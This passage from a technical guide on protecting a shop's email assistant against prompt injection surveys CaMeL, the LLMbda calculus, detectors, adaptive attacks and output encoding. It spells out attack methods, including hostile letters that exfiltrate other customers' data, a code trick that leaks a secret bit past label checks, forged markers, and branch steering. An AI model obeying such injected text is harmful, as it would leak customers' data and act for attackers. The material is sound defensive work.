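CaMeL's developers call the labels "capabilities", hence the system's name (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). Willison illustrates the policies with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The address comes from an email, so it is labelled untrusted, and the policy for sending mail allows only trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list of known addresses, the system sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve it.

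That policy would stop nearly every reply the shop sends, because customers' addresses come from their own emails. The assistant is supposed to write to strangers, and the shop's risk is that the assistant will send one customer's data to another. The policy therefore has to check who is allowed to read the message.

### The hostile complaint, line by line

Suppose the staff ask the assistant to answer each new letter with the state of the order it concerns. The planning model could write this program without having seen any letter:

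```
mail   = get_next_mail()
number = ask_quarantined("Which order is this letter about?",
                         mail.text, returns=OrderNumber)
order  = get_order(number)
answer = ask_quarantined("Answer the letter from this order record.",
                         mail.text, order, returns=Text)
send_mail(to=mail.sender, body=answer)
```

The mail tool gives each letter two permitted readers, its sender and the staff. The order tool gives each record the customer who placed the order and the staff. When the interpreter makes a value from two others, it combines their labels:

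```
sources(answer) = sources(mail.text) ∪ sources(order)
readers(answer) = readers(mail.text) ∩ readers(order)
```

The answer has all the sources of its ingredients, and only someone who may read every ingredient may read it. The shop needs one policy here:

```
send_mail(to, body): allow only if `to` is in readers(body)
```

The man complaining about the kettle has order 4127. He uses a hidden passage to ask for other customers' recent orders, but the program has no call that lists them, and the passage can't add one. He can still make the first quarantined call return 3980, Ana Ruiz's order number, which the interpreter accepts because it is well-formed.

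| Value | Permitted readers with 4127 | Permitted readers with 3980 |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.text` | sender, staff | sender, staff |
| `number` | sender, staff | sender, staff |
| `order` | sender, staff | Ana Ruiz, staff |
| `answer` | sender, staff | staff |
| Result of `send_mail` | allowed | denied |

With the changed number, the quarantined model may write Ana's address into the answer in plain words, in code or as the first letters of a poem. The interpreter never inspects the wording. It tracks the answer's sources, which include Ana's record and the letter, and only staff are allowed to read both. The recipient is not the customer who placed the order, so the policy denies the call. An employee can then deal with the letter.

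This works only if the labels are right, so the shop still has to check that a letter comes from the address it gives.

If the shop only ever needs this one program, a programmer can protect it with less work by having it search only the sender's own orders. CaMeL's advantage is that its policy applies to every program the planning model may write, including those nobody at the shop foresaw.

Neither method ensures that the reply is true. With the correct number, the sender can still get a message from the shop's address that promises him a free kettle, because he is allowed to read everything that went into it. A policy that based refunds only on trusted data would block every refund, since the claim that the lid is cracked comes from the customer. The shop could instead require that the order belong to the sender, and keep the limits on the amount and the card.

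### What the benchmark result covers

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications, such as a bank account, and plants injections in the data that the agent's tools return. Narisetty and colleagues, citing the CaMeL paper, report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks there with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded within its threat model, the attacks that its developers designed it to stop.

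According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*, this threat model treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trustworthy. The security claim therefore doesn't cover a poisoned request or a tool the owner has wrongly marked as safe.

The benchmark scored two injections as successful, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains why neither counts against the claim. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring program mistook the quoted text for a successful attack.

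The second exclusion is hard to dispute. The first is defensible for a benchmark, but it covers much of the shop's work, because the assistant reads letters to do some of what they request. CaMeL can stop a letter about one order from exposing details of another order, but it can't determine whether the customer should get a refund.

The policies also affect how many tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed about half as many with its policies on as with them off. The shop should therefore expect its loss to depend on how strict its own rules are, and should not assume a seven-point drop like the one from 84% to 77%.

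CaMeL's developers point out that extracting a value from a letter is easier than planning, so a smaller model could do it, perhaps on the shop's own computer. This may offset part of the cost of the extra tokens. If the smaller model ran on the shop's computer, the company that provides the planning model would never receive customers' letters or order records.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

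CaMeL was published without a proof that its interpreter enforces its labels. To get such a proof, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small, precisely defined programming language for agents. It has ordinary functions and commands to send a model a prompt, receive the response, temporarily copy the conversation and clear it. Every value has a label, as does the conversation.

In this language, a programmer can write the dual-model pattern in a few lines. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, asks about the letter there, then discards the copy and keeps the labelled answer. A response can also be code, which the interpreter runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if a model writes code after reading an untrusted letter, everything the code computes is untrusted too.

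The main theorem is a form of noninterference: hidden data must not affect what an observer sees. Garby and colleagues had to adapt the definition because models respond at random and some runs never produce a result, either because they go on forever or because a label check stops them. For a given starting point, let μ(q) be the probability that the observer sees result q. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of no result. Now change only the hidden data and call the new probabilities ν(q). The theorem says that μ and ν are always compatible, which means:

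```
there is an ω such that, for every result q,
    μ(q) ≤ ω(q)   and   ν(q) ≤ ω(q),
and the sum of ω(q) over all results is at most 1
```

If every run produces a result, μ and ν each add up to 1. There is then no room for ω to be larger than either, so all three are equal and the observer learns nothing. If some runs fail, the two can differ, but only by a limited amount:

```
½ · Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  ½ · (fail(μ) + fail(ν))
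```

Here fail(μ) is the probability of no result. If 2% of runs fail with one secret and 4% with another, the difference on the left is at most 3%. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

A second theorem covers a command called `endorse`, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. Many useful tasks need such a command, but it weakens the protection against acting on false data. Garby and colleagues prove that it doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. They checked both proofs with the program Lean. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and the proofs apply directly to it rather than to a separate design.

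The proofs assume that someone has labelled the data sources correctly and put the right checks in front of the tools. They also assume that all data sources are inside the program, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include real outside tools. The first assumption matters more for the shop. If someone forgets to mark the name field as untrusted, the proofs still hold, but the program treats any text in that field as trusted, including an attacker's.

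### Small leaks in CaMeL's interpreter

Comparing CaMeL's interpreter with their own rules, Garby and colleagues found several leaks. One of them concerns code that doesn't run. An attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above some threshold, and CaMeL correctly blocks a program that tests the balance and then sends a mail. The following program, a version of a trick that Fenton described in 1974, gets past the labels:

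```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > threshold:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_mail(to=attacker, body="above the threshold")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter sets `poor` to false and labels it secret, because the change depended on the balance. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The last test therefore appears to involve no secret, and the program sends the mail. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and the program sends the attacker no mail. The attacker can therefore learn whether the balance is above the threshold by checking whether a mail arrives.

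The LLMbda calculus closes the equivalent gap for conversations by stopping any program that would write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

The other leak is in CaMeL's error recovery. If a program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter has the planning model write a new one, and the interpreter doesn't track labels through that loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so someone who can cause enough attempts can collect the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass through the loop, which makes this harder but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

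A customer can't write either kind of program, because the planning model doesn't read his letter. Both leaks require a plan that already has the wrong structure, perhaps because an employee pasted hostile text into a request. A third flaw is more urgent for the shop because an ordinary plan could trigger it. Inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result trusted, so a greeting that combines "Dear" with the name field would have lost the warning attached to the name.

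Programs can also leak information without breaking any rule about labels, through what are called side channels. If a plan opens a customer's link once for each open order in the shop, whoever runs the linked server can count the orders, even though no request contains private data. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated some side-channel attacks on their own system. The shop can avoid this leak by never letting private data determine how often, or when, a program contacts an outside server.

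To test whether an agent can do useful work under sound rules, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori in their language. To solve the retry problem, the planning model tests its program on invented data and repairs it until it works before running it on the real account, so an error message can't contain anything a stranger wrote. On the banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models.

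In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so writing the plan first was enough to stop the attack. Labels made a difference only in the other 47, and with so few cases even a perfect score is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as about 92%. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the agent had to make whatever payment a file specified. Removing the `endorse` command stopped both attacks but also reduced the number of completed runs. This test is reported for only two models, and completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one and from 31 to 26 with the other.

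### When the plan has to depend on the letter

A planning model can write a branch for each kind of letter and use the quarantined model's answer to choose between them. As with any branching plan, though, this lets the customer choose the branch. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent into the branch an attacker wants.

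Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without policies. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that took the instructions one by one and called the matching tool for each. Although the planning model had never read the file, whoever wrote the file could now call any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way, but none did with policies on. A plan can thus undo all the protection gained by keeping untrusted text from the planning model, so whoever reviews plans should look for programs that choose their tools based on untrusted text.

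Some systems, such as Microsoft's FIDES, call the planning model again after each step but hide untrusted results from it, so it can adapt the plan to whatever it may safely know. But if the next step depends on a hidden result, the system must first make that result trustworthy. Under a strict rule from Seip and colleagues, a component that never sees the result first works out, from trusted sources only, which values would be acceptable. Ordinary code then checks the result against those values. An attacker can make the check fail but can't change what it accepts. Asking another model whether the result looks right would break the rule, because the result could contain text that persuades that model to accept it.

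The shop can apply this to order numbers. Code gets the sender's orders from the database, without using the letter, and accepts the quarantined model's number only if it matches one of them. Code could check a delivery address against the addresses in the customer's account in the same way. The shop has no such check for the claim that the lid is cracked, because the customer is its only source. An employee has to judge that claim, or the shop has to cap refunds at an amount it can afford to lose.

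### What people read, and what they have to write

CaMeL's policies control tool calls, so they don't block a false sentence in the staff summary if it involves no forbidden call. The labels also let the letter's text reach the staff, because they are allowed to read every letter. Willison describes an attack that works even if the display removes all links. The quarantined model encodes private data as a string of characters and tells the user to paste it into a certain website to get an amusing picture. He is usually sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he thinks a model that warns users about such requests might help, since a false alarm does little harm.

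A more reliable use of the interpreter's existing labels would be to display any line in the summary that comes from a customer's letter as the customer's claim, separately from facts in the shop's records. An employee who sees "the manager has approved a refund" marked as the customer's words has a reason to check. A persuasive lie can still fool the employee, so fixed categories remain safer wherever staff can do without free text.

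Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who must approve too many actions will stop reading what they approve. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still has trouble thinking through such rules, so a shop owner is unlikely to do better alone. The software's developer can reduce the work by supplying policies with each tool, because a rule such as "send an order record only to its customer" suits almost any shop.

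Nikolaou and colleagues try to catch problems before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the planning model's program into a map of all the steps it could take, and a standard verification tool checks the map against written rules. One of their rules reads:

```
AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

AG means "at every step of every possible run". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. If some run would break a rule, the tool returns that run as a counterexample, which the planning model can use to repair the program. No customer's letter is involved yet, so a failed plan wastes no tool calls.

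CaMeLoT can also check that a program will eventually do something, which can't be expressed naturally in a policy that applies to one call at a time. For example, the shop could require every letter about an injury to reach an employee before the program ends. The check has to allow for a loop repeating any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeLoT can have a language model translate a rule from ordinary English into logic, but people still have to do the main work of thinking of the rule, and they have to notice if the translation is wrong.

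### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents work by looking at a screen and moving the mouse, which is hard to do when the planning model isn't allowed to see the screen. A policy can check a call to `send_mail` because its meaning is clear, but a click at certain coordinates might close a window or delete an account, depending on what is there.

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to such agents in January 2026. Their planning model writes the whole program before any model has processed the screen, with branches for what might appear. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks a prediction such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the program takes the matching branch. The programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in these longer programs are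 fallbacks that don't run.

The system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a task counted as solved if any of five independent programs succeeded. The first program succeeded on 28% of the tasks. To benefit from the other four, a user would need to be able to recognise which one had worked and undo the failures.

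Attackers can't insert new actions into these programs, but they can choose between the existing ones by changing the quarantined model's input. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program had a routine for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack in simple banners but not in more complex ones. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels also fooled a second, independent model that checked the first one's answer.

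In October 2026, Seip and colleagues proposed showing the planning model a screenshot with everything covered except the parts that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and fixed labels. Rules for each kind of page determine what to uncover. If a rule is missing, the region stays covered, which makes the agent less useful but lets nothing hostile through. The agent may click only in uncovered regions, and it uses the endorsement checks described above for values from covered regions.

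On one of the developers' benchmarks, this agent completed 86.2% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, while the adapted CaMeL completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded. The developers ran these tests themselves, and they assumed that the user has listed which websites and mail contacts to trust and that nobody has broken into those sites. A shop could use the method to operate its courier's website. It would help less with the shop's mail, because customers are strangers and their messages would stay covered.

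### Whether anyone uses it

The CaMeL results come from research software. Google has published code for CaMeL and Microsoft has published code for FIDES, and Foerster and colleagues built on both. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form of FIDES. This shows that related methods are used outside research, but not that any company runs CaMeL in a product, though a vendor could do so without announcing it. A shop that buys an assistant should therefore ask the vendor whether the model that chooses the tool calls ever receives text from customers, and which code checks a value's origin before each call.

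CaMeL takes considerable work to build. Narisetty and colleagues class it among the defences that require developers to rewrite the agent, while some others can be placed in front of an existing agent. For the kettle shop, a rewrite would mean assigning readers to every letter and order record, writing policies for replies and refunds, and replacing the loop in which one model reads and acts. It makes sense to start with the letters that the simpler designs can't handle.

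## Clean what has to cross: filters, fixed formats and safe display

Some of the letter's content has to reach the rest of the system, even if the planning model never sees the complaint about the kettle. The shop needs to know which order the complaint concerns, the customer expects an answer, and the staff want to read about the problem. A designer can clean this content before a model reads it, when the quarantined model returns its result, or just before the output takes effect.

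Prose has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because customers' messages can include instructions that the shop wants to receive, such as "Please cancel the second kettle."

The shop therefore has to accept either some errors or a narrow range of messages. It can use a filter to guess which passages are hostile, knowing that some guesses will be wrong, or it can use a fixed format that allows so few different messages that someone can check them all in advance. Only the fixed format sanitises the data, because any text that a filter wrongly accepts can still carry instructions.

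### Marking untrusted passages

The easiest measures leave the untrusted text unchanged. "Spotlighting" puts markers around it to show the model where it begins and ends, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's task after it.

An attacker may forge the closing marker, so that the rest of the letter seems to come from someone else. HTML escaping, which some web template engines apply by default, prevents only some of these forgeries. It replaces angle brackets and a few other characters, so it spoils a forged marker written with angle brackets but not one written with square brackets or plain words. Developers who build prompts with such an engine may assume that it prevents forgery, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests that assumption for one engine. A safer marker contains a random string that the software generates for each request, as in the system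 that Shkolnikov (2026) describes in *Composable Trust for Language Models*. The sender can't guess the string, but the model can still ignore the marker.

How much marking helps depends on the task and the model. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had the small model gpt-4o-mini read security logs, in which attackers choose the content of many fields. When a malicious entry included a false claim to come from an administrator, the model called it harmless 68% of the time. Tags around each field and a warning about untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Summaries were harder to protect, as a forged end-of-log marker made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases without the tags and 75% with them.

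*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) found that spotlighting roughly halved the success rate of single attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, from 14.4% to 6.7%. It didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate went from 22.2% to 23.3%. Spotlighting takes so little effort that the shop may as well use it, but the shop should test it on its own model first.

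### Detectors and rewriting

A detector is a separate program that tries to recognise hostile text before the main model reads it. The simplest kind searches for known phrases. Ul Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, built one that caught all 100 attacks and blocked none of the 50 harmless requests in a test they wrote themselves. It took 0.04 milliseconds. They warn that this result does not guarantee robustness. The sample attack they print is a direct command to override earlier instructions, which is what their rules look for. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, commands like that never worked, even without a defence. A filter for such phrases may therefore mostly stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

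Trained detectors can recognise more hostile text than a list of phrases can, but they too depend on that text looking hostile. Pai's injections read like ordinary professional commentary, such as a paragraph in a fund report claiming that analysts now consider the risk low. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, lowered attack success only from 21.1% to 20.0%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 72.2% to 64.4%. A similar letter to the shop might mention in passing that other buyers of this kettle got their money back without returning it.

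A second model can rewrite the letter in neutral language instead of judging it, and pass on only the new version. This worked best in Pai's comparison, reducing attack success to between 3.3% and 10.0% on the three models. Shkolnikov has a model reduce untrusted text to plain factual statements and then marks the result. With an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, the share of attacks that failed rose from 27% to 94%, while the quality of answers to harmless requests fell by about 4%.

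In Shkolnikov's test, the defense stopped 87% of adaptive attacks, so about one in eight still succeeded. Pai did not test adaptive attacks and leaves open whether someone could write an injection that survives the rewriting. The rewriting model has to read the hostile letter, so an attacker can target it directly. Rewriting also can't remove a false claim that looks like any other fact. In 64.5% of the successful attacks Pai examined, the agent's output had the same structure as a legitimate conclusion.

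### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best-known test of such defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reports attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some use marking or carefully worded prompts, some train the model on known attacks, some add a detector, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

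All of Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring how well it worked and revising the best attempts. They used four methods. They used the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, ran an evolutionary search in which a model rewrote the best earlier attempts, and held a competition for human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they exceeded 90% success against most of the 12 defences.

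The table shows their results for the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
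| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (secret) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

A developer who tested only the fixed attack would have judged MELON and PIGuard perfect. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The attacker rarely needed all 800 attempts. Successful searches against defended agents took a median of 14 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

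MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's own. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably come from an injection in the data. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only during the user's task. In one test, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the search for attacks used a description of the defence.

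More than 500 people entered the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

These attackers knew more than the shop's customers do. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the detector's confidence score. The models also date from 2025, and the latest ones resist injection better. But a better model doesn't fix the filter in front of it, and combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

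*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The success rate of the most successful attack against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that He and colleagues describe as vulnerable. The direction of the result agrees with Nasr and colleagues, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

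He and colleagues argue that these defences are weak because they all judge whether the text looks or acts like an injection, and the attacker controls the text. They instead trained a model to check, after each tool result, whether its next action follows from the user's task. Adaptive attacks then succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another. This check suits a user who asks for something specific, but it would help the shop less, because a refund or an order lookup can easily follow from a task like "answer today's mail".

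### A prompt that no fast filter can recognise

Perhaps a much better filter would solve the problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter much faster than the model can do so. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. A well-known puzzle requires the number

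```
s = 2^(2^t) mod N
```

where N is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't speed this up. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle, which is quick to do.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between possible words. The attacker lets the digits of the puzzle make those choices, so the result looks like any other innocent prompt.
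3. The target model works out the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't examine the model's internals while in use. Ball and colleagues also construct the target model for the proof, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They defend the speed assumption by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need a safeguard.

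Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter can guarantee protection for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filtering without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle, and it doesn't show that the shop's filter will fail with the shop's model. They also prove limits for filters that check a model's output and, under further assumptions, for filters that rewrite prompts, so rewriting a letter can't come with a general guarantee either.

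### What filters are still good for

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most hostile mail to a kettle shop will probably be unsophisticated.

False alarms do little harm if the shop sends flagged letters to an employee instead of rejecting them. If it receives 500 genuine letters a day and the filter flags 2% of them, the employee has ten more letters to read. A sudden rise in flagged letters is also a sign that someone is trying to attack the assistant. The automatic acknowledgement should be the same for every letter, so that the sender can't use it to test the filter.

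A filter can lower the shop's estimate of its losses from hostile mail, but it is never a reason to remove a path from the diagram or raise the limit on refunds.

### Forty-eight possible messages

A fixed format doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the dual-model design and lets the quarantined model send the planning model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but not free text.

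In their shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model reads each product review and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planning model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review can't change much. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the files and line numbers to look at, but never the bug report itself. None of the injections that Jacob and colleagues tested succeeded against these agents.

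The kettle shop could let three values cross from each letter: one of eight categories, one of the sender's own three orders, and a flag for urgent cases. Code first confirms who the sender is and gets the three orders from the database. We can calculate the difference from free text in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and a standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space.

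```
500 free characters:  500 × log2(95)              ≈ 3,285 bits
the fixed format:     log2(8 × 3 × 2) = log2(48)  ≈ 5.6 bits
```

A designer can go through all 48 possible messages in an afternoon, whereas nobody could examine every possible message of 500 characters. Each row of the following table covers six of the 48, because the sender has three orders and the letter may or may not be urgent.

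| Category | What the code does | What a dishonest sender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Sends the status of the order | Information about his own order |
| Invoice | Sends a copy of the invoice | His own invoice |
| Return | Sends a prepaid returns label | Postage at the shop's expense |
| Address | Sends a link to the account page | Nothing until he logs in |
| Fault | Sends prepared safety advice and opens a case | An employee investigates a fault that doesn't exist |
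| Refund | Puts the request in an employee's queue | An employee reads a false claim |
| Injury | Alerts the safety manager | The manager investigates a false report |
| Other | Passes the letter to an employee | An employee's time |

The urgent flag moves a letter to the front of the employee's queue. Code rejects anything outside the format and treats the letter as "Other".

Even if the man who wants other customers' orders takes over the quarantined model completely, he won't get them, because none of the 48 messages is a request for them. He can get a returns label he doesn't need or get his letter marked urgent. If he sends 500 urgent reports of injuries, a customer with a real burn may have to wait. The code can prevent this by allowing only one urgent case per order.

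The format doesn't stop an attacker from choosing among the permitted values. Pandey and Bhujang limited the output for each log entry to a few fixed labels, but false claims of authority still got 33% of malicious entries labelled harmless, compared with 15% with tags alone. The result comes from one small model, but no format could have ruled out this error, since "harmless" has to be a permitted label. The shop should leave out any value that a fraudster would want to choose, such as "this claim looks genuine".

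The attacker may be someone other than the sender. Suppose a customer with a burnt hand attaches a report from a repair firm, and the firm has hidden text in it to get her letter sorted under "Delivery". The format allows this, and the injury might go unnoticed. A simple search for words such as "burn" or "hospital" helps, because the customer wants the shop to notice her injury and the firm's attachment can't remove the words from her letter. Code can send every letter containing one of these words to an employee, whatever category the model returns.

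Numbers also need limits. Jacob and colleagues argue that a whole number can't contain an instruction, but a number with enough digits can encode any text, which a program or model could then decode. Their scores avoid this problem because they only run from 0 to 10. They also keep lists of permitted values short, because choices from a long list could encode a message in the same way. With the shop's format, it would take about 590 letters to carry as much information as 500 free characters, and this would matter only if something put the pieces together.

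### How a summary field reopens the path

Developers who find eight categories too few may add a text field called "summary". The quarantined model can copy the hostile passage into this field, and the planning model will then read it as part of a valid result. Code can check that the field contains no more than 500 characters of text, and software that forces a model to return a given structure controls which fields exist and their types, but neither controls the content of the text.

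A shorter field doesn't solve this, because even fifty characters can carry up to 328 bits, enough for a brief command with an order number. Fields called "reason", "product name" or "other, please specify" have the same problem if the model can write anything in them.

Jacob and colleagues faced this problem with their calendar agent, which needs a description of each meeting. They keep the description in a hidden variable, as in Willison's design. The shop can do the same with a summary for its staff, which protects the planning model but not the employee who reads the summary.

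Misleading data also remain a problem, and Jacob and colleagues say their method isn't meant to solve it. If a reviewer praises a bad kettle, a correct reading of the review will still give the kettle a high score. The format also can't carry anything its designer didn't foresee, so an employee has to read any letter that doesn't fit one of the 48 messages.

### Cleaning at the sink

Some free text has to reach people, so the software also has to clean the model's output just before it takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues credit two measures with containing cross-site scripting: output encoding and a policy on where a page may load executable content from. Both also work on model output, because browsers, unlike language models, follow a formal grammar. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list still includes improper output handling.

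OWASP advises developers to choose the encoding according to where the output will go. For a web page, code replaces the characters that HTML treats as markup:

```
model output:    Order <b>4127</b> left on Tuesday.
after encoding:  Order &lt;b&gt;4127&lt;/b&gt; left on Tuesday.
```

The browser then shows the tags as ordinary characters, and it would also show a script there as text instead of running it. This doesn't make the text safe for other sinks. If staff open the daily summary in a spreadsheet program, for instance, a line that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula.

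HTML encoding alone doesn't remove links and images either. Many chat programs use Markdown, in which links and images are written with square brackets and parentheses, and HTML encoding leaves those characters unchanged. If the software converts Markdown to HTML after encoding the text, any image in it appears and the browser requests the image's address. EchoLeak got past a filter that detected one way of writing links but not another. The shop should turn off Markdown in the staff summary or allow only headings and lists.

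For links that customers need, the model can write a placeholder such as "tracking link", and code can insert the correct address from the order record, so an attacker has no address to change. If the model must supply an address, code should compare the exact server name with a list of approved servers and reject everything else. The designer must also check what each approved server does with a request. A content security policy, which tells the browser which servers a page may use, adds protection in case the code lets a bad address through.

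The shop's policy doesn't apply in the customer's mail program, which may turn any plain web address into a link. Replies should therefore be plain text, and code should remove invisible characters and every web address it didn't insert itself.

The shop can rely on older rules for the assistant's other outputs. An order number goes into a parameterised query, and the database account that runs the query can only read orders. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the weaker alternative of telling the model in its prompt to refuse requests to delete data or to open addresses outside a list. In one test, a prompt with such a list held against four direct attacks on every model. The paper still calls prompt rules a guardrail and not a security boundary, because some vendors' models follow them less reliably than others. Code that checks the address after the model has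 written it doesn't rely on the model to follow a rule.

The software should never pass model output straight to a shell or to a function that runs text as code. If staff want a chart of the week's complaints, the model can choose from charts that a programmer has prepared. If a developer uses generated code, someone has to review it first, including the names of any packages it installs. OWASP warns that models sometimes invent package names, and that developers who trust them may download malware.

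### Showing readers where text comes from

Encoding controls what a browser does with a sentence, but an employee also needs to know who wrote it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the display track which field each piece of text came from, and that the model cite specific fields when it calls an entry harmless. The staff summary could separate customers' claims from the shop's records by showing the claims in a shaded box headed "From the customer's letter", and code could add a link to the original letter.

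Code has to draw the box, because a letter can contain any words, including a heading that says "From the shop's records". If the code encodes the letter correctly, a sender who types that heading can't make it look like the real one.

When a model combines several sources in one paragraph, code can no longer display each one in its own box, so the model has to name the sources itself. Shkolnikov measured how often the model attributes a fact from a less trusted source to that source. With his rewriting and marking, the rate rose from 0% to 92%. That helps readers, but it still leaves about one such fact in twelve without a warning.

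### What no encoding removes

Text can do harm without any markup. A reply can give the phone number of a fake support line, and the customer may call it and read out her card details. Removing web addresses doesn't prevent this, though code could also remove phone and account numbers that aren't the shop's own. The staff summary can likewise contain a false approval. If a letter contains a jailbreak, the reply may include insults or dangerous instructions, and HTML encoding doesn't change their meaning.

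The most serious example for the shop is still advice about the cracked lid. "You can go on using the kettle" contains no link, code or private data, so every check in this chapter would let it through. A detector might miss it too, since the sentence is polite and on topic. For questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, the shop should send advice that a person has written and checked in advance. The model can help choose the product and the type of fault, but if there is any doubt, the prepared text should tell the customer to stop using the kettle.

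## Label data by origin and check every action

A plain-text reply with no links can still give a stranger Ana Ruiz's address, and no filter can detect from the wording that the stranger shouldn't have it. The software has to track where the text came from. Computer scientists have had a method for this since the 1970s, called information-flow control. Ordinary code labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before each action. CaMeL does this for programs that its planning model writes in advance, but the method also works for agents that choose each step as they go.

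### Two labels and a rule for combining them

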